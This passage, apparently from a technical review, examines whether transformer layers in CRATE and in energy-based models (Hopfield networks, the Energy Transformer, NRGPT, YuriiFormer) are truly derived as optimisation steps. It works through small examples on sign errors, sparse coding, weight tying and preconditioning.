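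The eigenvalue argument also leaves a gap, because it concerns the omitted and retained terms of the truncated gradient, while the layer uses softmax weights. In one dimension, the conclusion still holds with softmax weights. Let m(t) be the softmax average that a token at position t receives. A larger t shifts weight towards larger tokens, so m(t) never falls as t rises, and t·m(t) is never less than t·m(0). Since m(0) is the plain mean of the tokens, the sum of t·m(t) over all N tokens is at least N times the squared mean, so it cannot be negative. Adding m(t) to every t therefore cannot reduce the sum of squares, which is all that Rᶜ depends on in one dimension. In more dimensions, the same reasoning shows that the total squared length of the projected tokens never falls, but Rᶜ also depends on their directions, so the proof does not carry over completely.

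Hu and colleagues propose reversing the sign, so that the layer computes Z − MSSA(Z), and call the resulting network CRATE-N. They present it as a more faithful way of reducing Rᶜ. It does reduce Rᶜ in simple cases, but it may do so by removing the wrong part of the tokens. For example, if two unit-length tokens z₁ and z₂ lie at 60° to each other in one two-dimensional subspace and γ = 1, subtracting the softmax average leaves 0.38(z₁ − z₂) and 0.38(z₂ − z₁). This removes the direction the tokens shared and leaves only their difference. An exact gradient step instead shrinks the difference proportionally faster than the shared direction, so flipping the sign does not restore the kind of compression that the gradient performs. Hu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that a more faithful step does not necessarily give a better model.

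### Could normalisation restore the intended step?

CRATE's defenders could reply that the network may still be taking the intended step if a later normalisation removes a factor of 2. If A is the attention output at γ = 1, then Z + A is twice the average of Z and A, and that average is the derived step with κ = ½. The CRATE models that Hu and colleagues train apply layer normalisation before each operation, but the toy experiment does not. The calculations that follow test this reply and come from neither group.

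Two tokens at 1 and 0.5 in a one-dimensional subspace have Rᶜ = 0.405, in natural-log units. The update Z + A raises it to 0.889. Halving the result gives 0.401, so the reply is right about the sign, but the decrease is only 0.004. An exact step with κ = 0.5 reaches 0.282, a reduction almost thirty times as large. The halved update can also raise Rᶜ. With tokens at 3 and 0.5, Rᶜ goes from 1.164 to 1.249, because the long token hardly moves while it pulls the short one towards it.

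Halving everything only roughly approximates normalisation, which fixes each token's length separately, leaving only its direction free. Two dimensions are enough to show the effect, so the table gives Rᶜ for two unit-length tokens in a single two-dimensional subspace, with γ = 1. "Rescaled" means that both tokens are returned to unit length after the step. The exact step uses κ = 0.5.

| Angle between the tokens | Before | Z + A | Z + A, rescaled | Exact step, rescaled |
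|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.661 | 1.260 | 0.613 | 0.642 |
| 120° | 0.661 | 1.355 | 0.679 | 0.642 |

The reply holds for the pair at 60°, where the rescaled update compresses even more than the exact step, but it fails for the pair at 120°. Reversing a token's direction leaves the coding rate unchanged because the token stays on the same line, so the two pairs start with equal rates. At 120°, however, the correlation is negative and the softmax still gives a small positive weight, which turns the pair towards a right angle, where the coding rate is highest.

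The second case is hard to dismiss because CRATE models the tokens in each subspace as a zero-mean Gaussian, in which opposed pairs are as common as aligned ones. Normalisation can therefore make the step work in heads where most tokens point roughly the same way, but two-token examples cannot show how often this happens in trained heads.

Hu and colleagues found that complete CRATE networks behave better than the attention step alone. Before any training, the full sparse rate reduction objective improved almost steadily over the first nine layers and then worsened. They conjecture that the ReLU in the other half of the block also does some of the compression. If so, the block may improve the objective even though the attention step was derived with the wrong sign, but the improvement would not come from attention.

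### What the CRATE group has said since

Yu and colleagues never claimed that the approximations were tight. In the appendix, they call them the "simplest possible choices" and invite others to refine them. They are less cautious about the result in their longer account, where they describe attention as "an unrolled gradient descent step" that minimises the coding rate.

The 2026 textbook does not list Hu and colleagues' paper in its bibliography. Its remarks on small norms and long sequences concern the size of the truncated term, not the missing −κγZ on which the sign argument depends. Two other architectures in the book are more relevant to the dispute because they derive their layers without truncating the inverse.

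### An upper bound in place of the truncation

The Token Statistics Transformer starts from a different bound on the coding rate. For a group of tokens with second-moment matrix M (their covariance, if the mean is zero), the rate depends on the eigenvalues of M through a sum of f(λᵢ(M)), where f(x) = log(1 + (d/ε²)x). Buchanan and colleagues show that for any orthogonal matrix Q,

Σᵢ f(λᵢ(M)) ≤ Σᵢ f((QᵀMQ)ᵢᵢ)

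The two sides are equal when Q diagonalises M. The proof needs f to be concave and non-decreasing, with f(0) = 0. The right side uses only diagonal entries, which are the average squared coordinates of the tokens along the columns of Q, so its gradient involves no matrix inverse. With the learned matrix Uₖ in the role of Q, a gradient step on the bound changes token j to

zⱼ − (τ/N) Σₖ Πⱼₖ UₖDₖUₖᵀzⱼ

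Here τ is a step size, and Πⱼₖ is the estimated probability that token j belongs to subspace k, taken from the formula for denoising a single token. Dₖ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of f at each average square. They are always positive, large for directions in which the group barely varies and close to zero for directions in which it varies a lot.

The attention term now has a minus sign, and the step suppresses weak directions most, as the exact gradient does. For the lone token at s = 2, with f(x) = log(1 + x), the gradient of the bound is 0.4, the same as the exact gradient.

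An upper bound is also safer to minimise than a lower bound. If an upper bound equals the true rate at the current tokens, a step that lowers the bound must also lower the rate, whereas lowering a lower bound does not guarantee this. But the upper bound equals the rate only if Uₖ diagonalises the group's second-moment matrix, and Buchanan and colleagues say that finding such matrices for every input would be impractical. They use learned matrices and do not enforce orthogonality in practice. The gradient also treats the probabilities Πⱼₖ as fixed, although the layer computes them from the tokens. The derivation therefore gets the direction of the step right but does not guarantee that the rate falls in a trained network.

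The resulting operator contains no dot products between tokens. One token affects another only through the averages in Dₖ, so computation grows linearly, not quadratically, with the number of tokens. The exact gradient also lacks weights for individual pairs of tokens, so a more careful derivation from the coding rate produces an operator less like ordinary attention.

### A different purpose for the plus sign

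The textbook's attention-only transformer keeps the softmax and the plus sign but judges the layer by another quantity. Each token consists of a signal, drawn from a standard Gaussian in its own subspace, and weaker Gaussian noise in all the other subspaces. The layer is

Z + η Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ φ(Cₖ)

where η is the step size and φ is a softmax followed by a threshold τ (unrelated to the step size above). Weights above τ become τ and the rest become zero. For each group of tokens, Buchanan and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the part inside the correct subspace divided by the size of the part outside it.

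They prove that, with high probability, every layer multiplies this ratio by exactly 1 + ητ. The theorem assumes orthogonal subspaces, groups of equal size, many tokens, a subspace dimension p at least on the order of log N, and noise at most on the order of √(log N / p). The ratio also rose in simulations that used the ordinary softmax.

The threshold must be above ½, and softmax weights sum to 1, so at most one weight in a column can pass. In a token's own subspace, its dot product with itself is about p and far exceeds the others, so the weight that passes is the one the token gives itself. In the remaining subspaces, where the token is only noise, no weight passes. The layer therefore multiplies each signal by 1 + ητ and leaves the noise unchanged, and no information moves between tokens.

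The theorem applies to tokens with large norms, for which the softmax is sharp and the truncated series at γ = 1 diverges. It justifies the plus sign, which CRATE's derivation does not, but as a way to raise the signal relative to the noise rather than as descent on Rᶜ. Under the theorem's assumptions, Rᶜ increases at every layer because the signals' norms grow and nothing else shrinks.

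## The sparse-coding step, and the block that is actually trained

The attention step leaves R and the sparsity penalty to the second half of the block. Write Y for the tokens as they leave attention. The second half should choose the next token matrix Z so as to make

λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z)

small. R is the only term in the objective that keeps the tokens from shrinking to zero, yet Yu and colleagues arrive at a step that does not contain it.

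### How the expansion term drops out

The gradient of R is αZ(I + αZᵀZ)⁻¹, so following it would bring a matrix inverse back into every layer. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues introduce a dictionary D, a learned d × d matrix, and look for a sparse Z that satisfies Y = DZ. They assume that DᵀD ≈ I. Multiplying by such a matrix hardly changes the dot products between tokens, so

R(Z) ≈ R(DZ) = R(Y)

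The right side does not depend on Z, so R is now a constant and the step only has to make Z sparse. At best, this argument shows that sparsifying does not reduce R. Nothing after the attention step increases R, so the second half of the block cannot make up for any expansion that the attention step fails to provide.

There is also very little to optimise in the problem as stated. A square, invertible D allows exactly one Z with DZ = Y, so any sparsity has to come from the choice of D. Yu and colleagues then relax the problem to a Lasso, which lets DZ differ from Y, and require every entry of Z to be non-negative, as some earlier sparse-coding networks did:

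minimise ½‖Y − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ over Z ≥ 0

One ISTA step on this problem, starting from Z = Y, gives the second half of the CRATE block:

Z = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

Here η is the step size. The non-negativity constraint undermines the argument for removing R. If D is orthogonal, the only exact code for Y is DᵀY, which will usually have negative entries. When it does, no non-negative Z satisfies Y = DZ, and R(Z) need not equal R(Y).

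### One token through the step

Take a token x = (0.5, −0.3), let η = λ = 0.1, and let D be the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Then:

- Dx = (0.58, 0.06), so x − Dx = (−0.08, −0.36).
- Dᵀ(x − Dx) = (−0.28, −0.24), and adding a tenth of this to x gives (0.472, −0.324).
- Subtracting ηλ = 0.01 gives (0.462, −0.334), and ReLU turns this into (0.462, 0).

The result is sparse, but the dictionary contributed little to that. The second entry was already negative, so ReLU alone would have produced (0.5, 0). R also changes, because for a single token it depends only on the token's length, which falls from 0.58 to 0.46.

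Because D is orthogonal here, the Lasso has an exact solution, ReLU(Dᵀx − λ) = (0.12, 0). The output of one step is still far from this solution, and its Lasso objective of 0.221 is worse than the 0.170 of the all-zero code. Later steps could correct this if they continued solving the same problem, but the next layer in CRATE has a different dictionary and a different Y to encode.

ReLU affects the coding rates more than the derivation suggests. Suppose the entries of the tokens are independent standard Gaussians, as they might roughly be before training. ReLU then halves the tokens' mean squared length. It also makes them more alike. Two typical tokens are almost at right angles before ReLU, but afterwards the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.32, because every nonzero entry is positive. Shorter and more similar tokens take fewer bits to code. This fits the conjecture by Hu and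 colleagues that ReLU does some of the compressing, but under the same assumptions ReLU lowers R as well as Rᶜ.

### The stricter derivation

An appendix to the CRATE paper contains a second derivation that keeps R. Yu and colleagues introduce it by conceding that their choice of the Lasso, although it works well in practice, is "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification".

The second derivation uses majorisation-minimisation, which lowers an upper bound that equals the original function at the current point. Yu and colleagues find a quadratic bound of this kind for −R, with curvature 9α/4. They then assume that the tokens in Y have unit length and are all orthogonal to one another, so that YᵀY = I. The inverse in the gradient of R becomes a plain number, and the gradient is just αY/(1 + α). A proximal step for the ℓ1 norm and the non-negativity constraint, with an orthogonal D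 to supply the coordinates, gives

Z = ReLU((1 + 4/(9(1 + α))) DᵀY − 4λ/(9α))

R remains only as the factor in front of DᵀY, which stretches every token equally. With six heads and ε² = p/N, α is 6 and the stretch is about 6%.

When tokens are partly redundant, the gradient of R lengthens weak directions proportionally more than strong ones, which is how it would keep the representation from collapsing. The derivation assumes orthogonal tokens, the one case in which this effect is absent. Among tokens of unit length, R is already at its maximum when they are orthogonal, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the assumption on the grounds that they expect it to hold at initialisation, when the subspaces are random, so the derivation is weak evidence about a trained network. They suggest that it could be extended to nearly orthogonal tokens with extra normalisation.

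The resulting layer also differs from the one in CRATE. It has no skip connection, meaning no path that carries Y forward in its old coordinates. For an orthogonal D, the ISTA step simplifies to

Z = ReLU((1 − η)Y + ηDᵀY − ηλ)

If η were 1, the two layers would differ only in the small stretch and the size of the threshold. CRATE uses η = 0.1, so nine-tenths of what enters the ReLU is Y itself. The stricter derivation therefore supports a layer that CRATE does not use. When Yu and colleagues trained CRATE-Base, one of their larger models, with that layer, it reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 70.8% with the usual step.

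Another gap is that majorisation-minimisation guarantees progress only after Y has been rotated to DᵀY. The rotation itself leaves R unchanged but can raise or lower the sparsity penalty, depending on what D has learned. It can also undo some of the compression, because tokens near the subspaces Uₖ move to lie near DᵀUₖ, while Rᶜ is still computed with Uₖ. For example, with the two coordinate axes as subspaces and γ = 1, rotating the token (1, 0) by 45° raises Rᶜ from 0.50 to 0.58 bits. CRATE relies on the next layer to learn subspaces that match the new coordinates.

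### Derivation, code and standard block

The network that Yu and colleagues train departs from even the simpler derivation. They acknowledge replacing the output matrices Uₖ in the attention step with a free matrix W "for the sake of implementation simplicity". The other changes appear in their pseudocode. The table compares the derived block, the coded block and a standard pre-norm transformer block. It assumes that the heads together have d dimensions and the standard MLP has 4d hidden units. The last row excludes biases and normalisation parameters.

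| | Derived block | CRATE as coded | Standard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to attention | Z | LN(Z) | LN(Z) |
| Query, key and value | Uₖᵀ for all three, with orthonormal columns in Uₖ | One shared matrix, unconstrained | Three separate matrices |
| Dot products before softmax | Unscaled | Divided by √p | Divided by √p |
| Output matrix of a head | γUₖ | Free matrix Wₖ | Free matrix Oₖ |
| Second half | ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ) | The same formula, applied to LN(Y) | Y + W₂ ReLU(W₁LN(Y) + b₁) + b₂ |
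| Residual connection around the second half | No | No | Yes |
| Position of the ReLU | At the output | At the output | Between two matrices |
| Weights per layer | 2d² | 3d² | 12d² |

The free output matrix, W, matters most for the optimisation reading. In the derived block, each head multiplies the tokens by UₖUₖᵀ, which is symmetric and projects onto a subspace. WₖUₖᵀ need not be symmetric, and training could make Wₖ equal to −Uₖ, which would give the reversed sign that Hu and colleagues built into CRATE-N. The dispute over the sign is therefore about the derived block, since in a trained CRATE the sign can differ between heads. Hu and colleagues say that W "contaminates the framework", which seems fair. But the model's published accuracy depends on W. Restoring the derived output matrices lowers the accuracy of CRATE-Base from 70.8% to 63.3%.

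Layer normalisation causes a less obvious mismatch. The attention step in the code computes its update at LN(Z) but adds it to Z, whereas a gradient step uses the gradient at its starting point. In the second half of the block, LN(Y) replaces Y everywhere, including in the term that resembles a skip connection, so the original token has no unaltered path through a CRATE block. A standard block has such a path because both of its halves add to their input.

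The code also does not enforce the assumption that made R constant. The pseudocode initialises D with independent random entries of variance 2/d. Any two columns are close to orthogonal, so D is incoherent in the usual sense, but hundreds of small overlaps add up. By a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues of DᵀD range from nearly 0 to about 8, while the derivation requires all of them to be near 1. Training may bring D closer to an orthogonal matrix, though the classification loss has no term that favours orthogonality.

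The same estimate may explain why, in one of the group's experiments, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy by about four points, while lowering it to 0.02 barely reduced accuracy. A gradient step on the Lasso's data term is guaranteed not to increase that term only if η is at most 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, a limit of about 0.25 at initialisation.

Accuracy changed little with λ, staying between 70.5% and 70.8% as λ went from 0.02 to 0.5. At the default settings the threshold is ηλ = 0.01, while the entries of a normalised token are typically about 1 in size. If they are roughly Gaussian, the threshold zeroes fewer than one entry in 200 beyond those that are already negative. In that case, most of the zeros in CRATE's output come from the non-negativity constraint, which was added to the objective, and hardly any come from the ℓ1 penalty, which replaces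 the objective's own sparsity term.

The standard block's MLP is a different kind of function from an ISTA step. Everything before the ReLU in an ISTA step is linear, so the step amounts to one d × d matrix, a constant offset and a ReLU. An MLP has a second matrix after its ReLU and a much wider hidden layer between the two matrices. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that sparse rate reduction is not properly defined for the standard block's separate query, key and value matrices.

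### Sparse outputs and sparse hidden units

Yu and colleagues say that the sparsifying role they give this step agrees with recent empirical studies. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured sparsity in ordinary transformers. They found that, on average, 3.0% of the MLP's hidden units were nonzero after the ReLU in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image model. They found such sparsity at every depth, and larger models were sparser.

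However, Li and colleagues counted zeros in the hidden vector h = ReLU(W₁LN(Y) + b₁), which exists only inside the MLP, while CRATE's objective counts nonzero entries of Z, the matrix that one layer passes to the next. In a standard block Z is Y + W₂h + b₂, which can have no zeros even when 97% of the entries of h are zero. The measurements are therefore not evidence that ordinary transformers lower ‖Z‖₀.

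One could still reasonably interpret this as sparse coding, with h as the code and W₂ as the dictionary, but that changes the objective, because the penalty now applies to h. Li and colleagues also found this sparsity when they trained on random labels or random inputs. Sparse coding is attractive as an explanation because real data consist of a few recurring patterns, which random inputs lack. Li and colleagues' result suggests that training a ReLU network produces much of this sparsity regardless of the data's structure.

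The two kinds of sparsity may also have different drawbacks. Zeros in h restrict what one MLP can add to a token, while zeros in Z restrict everything that later layers receive. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports that a CRATE language model predicts the next token less well than GPT-2, and conjectures that the sparsity introduced by the ISTA step may be a cause.

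### CRATE-α

When researchers tried to build larger versions of CRATE, they mainly changed the second half of the block. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) identify this half as the part that limits the model. They note that a standard MLP has eight times as many parameters as the ISTA step, and that a single step with an orthogonal dictionary can be ineffective at making tokens sparse. Their model, CRATE-α, changes the step in three ways.

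First, they make the dictionary overcomplete, with 4d columns instead of d. The code is then a separate matrix A with 4d numbers per token. The layer computes it with two ISTA steps that start from zero, and multiplies by D to return to d dimensions:

A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ + ηDᵀ(Y − DA₁) − ηλ)

Z = DA₂

This repairs one weakness of the original step. A wide dictionary can contain both a pattern and its negative, so non-negative codes can represent any token. However, the layer now outputs a reconstruction of Y, and the sparse matrix A₂ stays inside the layer. For the example token, let the dictionary consist of the two columns of the earlier D followed by their negatives, and keep η = λ = 0.1. Half the entries of the final code, (0.023, 0, 0, 0.084), are zero, but the output, (0.068, −0.053), has no zeros. The step therefore no longer optimizes the objective's sparsity term.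 The reason for treating R as constant also changes, because a matrix with more columns than rows cannot satisfy DᵀD ≈ I. R now stays roughly the same only if the reconstruction is good, and in the example the output has only about 15% of the token's length.

The second change decouples the dictionary, so the layer still uses D to compute the code A₂ but uses a separate matrix D̂ to produce the output D̂A₂. The Lasso penalizes the difference between DA₂ and Y but places no condition on D̂A₂. The output can therefore be any linear function of the code, and neither the Lasso nor the objective determines which one.

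Third, Yang and colleagues add a residual connection, so the layer computes

Z = Y + D̂A₂

With a single shared dictionary, adding DA₂ would be an odd way to denoise a token, because DA₂ approximates Y and adding it mostly makes the token longer. The example token would go from (0.5, −0.3) to (0.568, −0.353). CRATE's attention step has the same defect. Decoupling avoids the problem by letting D̂ learn a useful correction, but the derivation does not determine what that correction should be. Yang and colleagues describe the layer as finding sparse patterns in a token and then using them to refine it.

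In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the three changes raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points in turn. The first gain came with a dictionary four times as large, so it could reflect better sparse coding, extra parameters or both. They maintain that the new design preserves the model's mathematical interpretability. This is true of A₂, which is still the result of two steps towards a stated Lasso solution, but the token update no longer follows from an objective.

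The new layer is also very close to a standard MLP. With one ISTA step instead of two, it would compute Y + D̂ ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ), which is an MLP with W₁ = ηDᵀ, W₂ = D̂ and the same negative offset for every hidden unit. Conversely, any MLP with such offsets computes the first ISTA step of some Lasso problem, whatever its weights, so the match in form cannot show that a trained MLP is doing sparse coding.

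## Other objectives that yield attention-like blocks

Objectives other than sparse rate reduction also lead to blocks that resemble a transformer's. Most are energy functions borrowed from physics or models of memory. Some yield softmax attention without the approximations that CRATE needs, but they usually require tied weights, and each resulting block lowers its energy only under conditions that an ordinary transformer need not meet.

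### Softmax attention from a log-sum-exp energy

The cleanest derivation is that of Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*. Take one token x and hold fixed every token zⱼ that it attends to, including a copy of its own starting value. With the query and key matrices of a standard head, define

E(x) = −τ Σₖ log Σⱼ exp((Kₖzⱼ)ᵀ(Qₖx) / τ)

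The temperature τ is a positive number. The energy is low when the token's query matches at least one key well in each head.

For a single head, write sⱼ = (Kzⱼ)ᵀ(Qx)/τ. The gradient of sⱼ with respect to x is QᵀKzⱼ/τ, and the chain rule gives

∇ log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼQᵀKzⱼ / τ, with aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The weights aⱼ are exactly the softmax of the scores. The factor −τ in the energy cancels the 1/τ, so a gradient step of size 1, with all the heads included, is

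x ← x + Σₖ Qₖᵀ Σⱼ aₖⱼKₖzⱼ

With τ = √p, this is standard multi-head attention with its residual connection, constrained so that Vₖ = Kₖ and Oₖ = Qₖᵀ. Each head therefore has two matrices instead of four. Differentiating the objective produces the softmax directly, whereas in CRATE the softmax replaces a different matrix.

The energy is concave in x, so it never rises above its tangents. A tied attention step moves down the tangent, so a step of any length lowers E as long as the other tokens stay fixed. For example, suppose there is one dimension, all the matrices and τ equal 1, and the other tokens are fixed at 1 and 0.5. A token that starts at 0.5 then moves to 1.28, and its energy falls from −1.08 to −1.70.

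The same concavity means that E has no minimum. It keeps falling as x grows in a direction that has a positive dot product with some key. More layers would therefore not bring the token closer to a solution, and only normalisation keeps the token from growing indefinitely.

### Hopfield networks and free energies

The formula is older than this derivation. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) reached it from associative memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns and completes a damaged one by moving it to a nearby state of low energy. For stored patterns yⱼ, the energy is, up to a constant,

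E(x) = ½‖x‖² − τ log Σⱼ exp(yⱼᵀx / τ)

The update uses the concave-convex procedure, which replaces the concave second term with its tangent at the current x and minimises the result exactly. This gives x ← Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ, so the softmax average replaces x instead of being added to it. A gradient step of size 1 gives the same update, because the gradient is now x − Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ. So the term ½‖x‖² determines whether a full step has a residual connection.

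To recover transformer attention, Ramsauer and colleagues use the keys as stored patterns and the queries as states, then multiply the retrieved pattern by a value matrix. The energy does not include that matrix, so the guarantee of descent covers retrieval among the keys but not the head's final output.

*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) generalises such derivations by splitting them into three choices: an energy for each pair of tokens, a rule for combining the pair energies, and an optimisation algorithm. If the pair energy is −½(xᵀWzⱼ)² and the energies are added, one gradient step gives linear attention, which has no softmax. If the pair energy is −xᵀWzⱼ and the energies are combined using the Helmholtz free energy from physics, the total is the log-sum-exp energy above, and one gradient step gives softmax attention. The tying condition is a little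 looser than in causal energy minimisation, because only the product OV has to equal a multiple of QᵀK.

Changing the algorithm gives new layers, and the one based on Newton's method shows how loosely the energy constrains the result. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. For a concave energy, that matrix has no positive eigenvalues, so a Newton step goes uphill wherever the matrix is invertible. Ren and colleagues drop the minus sign and say the learned projections can absorb it. If so, the projections could also turn a downhill step into an uphill one.

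### When every token moves

All of these derivations move one token and hold its surroundings still, but in a transformer layer every token moves at once. Suppose that the objective is instead the sum of the log-sum-exp energies of all the tokens. Each token now appears in two roles, as a query in its own energy and as a key in the energies of the others. For one head, the downhill direction for token i is

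Qᵀ Σⱼ aᵢⱼKzⱼ + Kᵀ Σⱼ aⱼᵢQzⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The first sum is tied attention. The second, which standard attention lacks, sends information from each token back to the tokens it attends to.

The Energy Transformer of Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) descends an energy for the whole sequence, so it includes both sums. It replaces the MLP with a Hopfield network whose two weight matrices are transposes of each other. Hoover, Liang and colleagues designed it for tasks such as filling in the hidden patches of an image. A language model that predicts the next word needs a causal mask, which stops a token from using later tokens, but the second sum uses them. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) reports that simply adding the mask to the Energy Transformer removes the guarantee that its energy steadily decreases.

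NRGPT therefore gives every token its own energy, which depends only on that token and earlier ones. The update is

x ← x − η ∂E/∂g

where g is the normalised token and η is a square matrix that may be learned. The energy has a log-sum-exp term for attention and a second term for the MLP, and the two act in parallel. For each head, OV must equal ηQᵀK times a learned number. In the simplest version, the MLP's second matrix must equal η times the transpose of its first. A single block runs repeatedly, so all the layers share their weights.

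Dehmamy and colleagues prove that, once the earlier tokens have stopped moving, a token's energy falls if η is a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of scales in the normalisation layer. The first token depends on no others, so its energy falls from the start and it eventually settles. The second can then settle, and so on along the sequence. Until the tokens before it have settled, a token's energy may rise or fall. A model that runs for only six or twelve iterations may well stop before the later tokens reach that point.

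An earlier attempt covered a full block with a single energy for all the tokens. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, asked whether any energy has descent steps that match a transformer's forward pass. The attention part of their energy rewards tokens for being close together:

−Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

Since −exp(−s) is concave in s, its tangent is an upper bound, which here is a weighted sum of squared distances. A suitably rescaled gradient step on this bound moves token i towards a weighted average of all tokens. Expanding the square shows that the weight on token j is proportional to exp(zᵢᵀzⱼ − ½‖zⱼ‖²), which gives softmax attention when all tokens have the same norm. The learned matrices have to be symmetric and the same in every layer.

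A second part of the energy supplies the feed-forward step and its ReLU. The two steps alternate, which makes the descent inexact. At a minimum of the combined energy, the gradients of the two parts cancel, but usually neither is zero. The attention step then moves the tokens away from the minimum, and the feed-forward step does not bring them exactly back. Descent can therefore be guaranteed only at some distance from the minimum. Yang, Huang and Wipf fairly describe their techniques as addressing the obstacles "at least partially".

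### Energies for the MLP

Causal energy minimisation also covers the gated MLP of the Llama language models, which multiplies two hidden vectors entry by entry. Let h be the token as it enters the layer, and let φ be a function whose derivative is the non-linearity σ. The energy is −(Wh)ᵀφ(Ax), and one gradient step from x = h gives

x ← x + Aᵀ((Wh) ∘ σ(Ax))

where ∘ is entrywise multiplication. This is a gated MLP whose output matrix is the transpose of one of its input matrices. The derivation works because the gate Wh stays at its starting value while x moves. If the gate moved too, the gradient would contain another term. Each layer therefore builds a new energy from the token it receives, so even a stack with identical weights in every layer would not have to lower any single function of Z.

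*YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) tries to account for the ordinary GPT block without tying any weights. It combines an interaction energy, Σᵢⱼ exp(zᵢᵀzⱼ), with a potential energy defined on each token separately. It treats the query and key matrices as a change of coordinates, and the value matrix and the MLP's second matrix as preconditioners.

| Source | Energy | Algorithm | Weight tying |
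|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsauer and colleagues | ½‖x‖² minus log-sum-exp | Concave-convex procedure | None, but the value matrix lies outside the energy |
| Yang, Huang and Wipf | Pairwise attraction plus a feed-forward term | Alternating inexact descent | Symmetric matrices, shared by all layers |
| Energy Transformer | Log-sum-exp terms for the whole sequence plus a Hopfield term | Gradient descent on all tokens | Queries and keys fix the output; transposed MLP matrices |
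| Ren and colleagues | Free energy of one token | One gradient step | OV a multiple of QᵀK |
| Dehmamy and colleagues | Log-sum-exp plus an MLP term, per token | Gradient multiplied by η | OV a multiple of ηQᵀK; one block for all layers |
| Xu and colleagues | Log-sum-exp, then a gated term, per token | One or more gradient steps | V = K, O = Qᵀ; transposed MLP matrices |
| Zimin and colleagues | Interaction plus potential energy | Gradient step with free matrices | None |

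### A test for whether any energy exists

Before searching for the energy behind an update x + f(x), one can check whether f is a plain gradient of any function. The Jacobian of f is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. If f is the gradient of a smooth function, these entries are that function's second derivatives, which do not depend on the order of differentiation, so the Jacobian must be symmetric. Conversely, if f is smooth on the whole space and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then f is the gradient of some function.

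For x + Wx, f(x) = Wx and the Jacobian of f is W. If W is symmetric, f is the gradient of ½xᵀWx. The 90° rotation that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) has off-diagonal entries −1 and 1, so it is not symmetric and f is not the gradient of any function. The arrows of f run anticlockwise around the origin, so a function with these gradients would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

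*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) applies the test to softmax attention for one query with the other tokens fixed. In the notation used here, the Jacobian of one head is

OV C KᵀQ / √p

where C is the covariance of the attended tokens under the attention weights. C is always symmetric, but it changes with the context. For the whole product to be symmetric in every context, OV has to be a multiple of QᵀK, at least when QᵀK has rank two or more. So for a single head the tying in the table is necessary as well as sufficient. Several heads together could in principle cancel one another's asymmetries, but nothing in the architecture makes them do so.

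When all the tokens move, attention is not the gradient of any function, even with identity matrices. With tokens at 1 and 0.5 on a line and every matrix equal to 1, the attention output at the first token changes by 0.26 per unit change in the second, while the output at the second changes by 0.62 per unit change in the first. For a gradient, these rates would be equal. They differ because softmax divides by a different total for each token. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, measuring distances between token configurations with a rule that depends on the tokens themselves. Attention with symmetric weights is a gradient system under that rule, though not under ordinary Euclidean distance.

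Mathematicians who study attention as a flow in continuous time usually assume the symmetry their results depend on. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) requires each head to have a symmetric score matrix and a value matrix equal to it, and acknowledges that general transformers do not tie their values this way. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) relaxes the symmetry requirement on the scores under certain conditions on the initial tokens, but still requires symmetric value matrices. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether pretrained weights are close to symmetric.

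### What a preconditioner buys

A failed test rules out a plain gradient step, but optimisers often use a preconditioner P:

z ← z − P∇E(z)

This can speed up descent. Suppose E = ½(100a² + b²). Plain gradient descent needs a step size below 0.02, or a will overshoot zero and grow in magnitude, so each step removes less than 2% of b. If P divides the first entry of the gradient by 100 and leaves the second alone, a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum.

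If P is positive definite, so that gᵀPg > 0 for every nonzero vector g, the step still goes downhill when it is short enough. Without some such condition, preconditioning can explain anything. Let u be any update at all and let g be the gradient at the same point. If g is not zero, the matrix

P = −ugᵀ / (gᵀg)

satisfies −Pg = u. For E = ½‖z‖² at z = (1, 0), one choice of P sends the token sideways and another sends it straight uphill, and both count as modified gradient steps. The statement that an update is a preconditioned descent step on E therefore has content only when something constrains P. With P symmetric and positive definite, it says exactly that the update makes an acute angle with the downhill direction.

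Zimin and colleagues leave YuriiFormer's value matrix V free, except that all tokens in a layer share it. This constrains the form of the update, which must be a fixed linear function of the softmax average, but not its direction. For the interaction energy with identity queries and keys, the gradient for token i is a positive multiple of its softmax average m, so the update Vm changes the energy, to first order, in proportion to mᵀVm. The energy rises if V is the identity, falls if V is minus the identity, and does not change to first order if V is a rotation by 90°.

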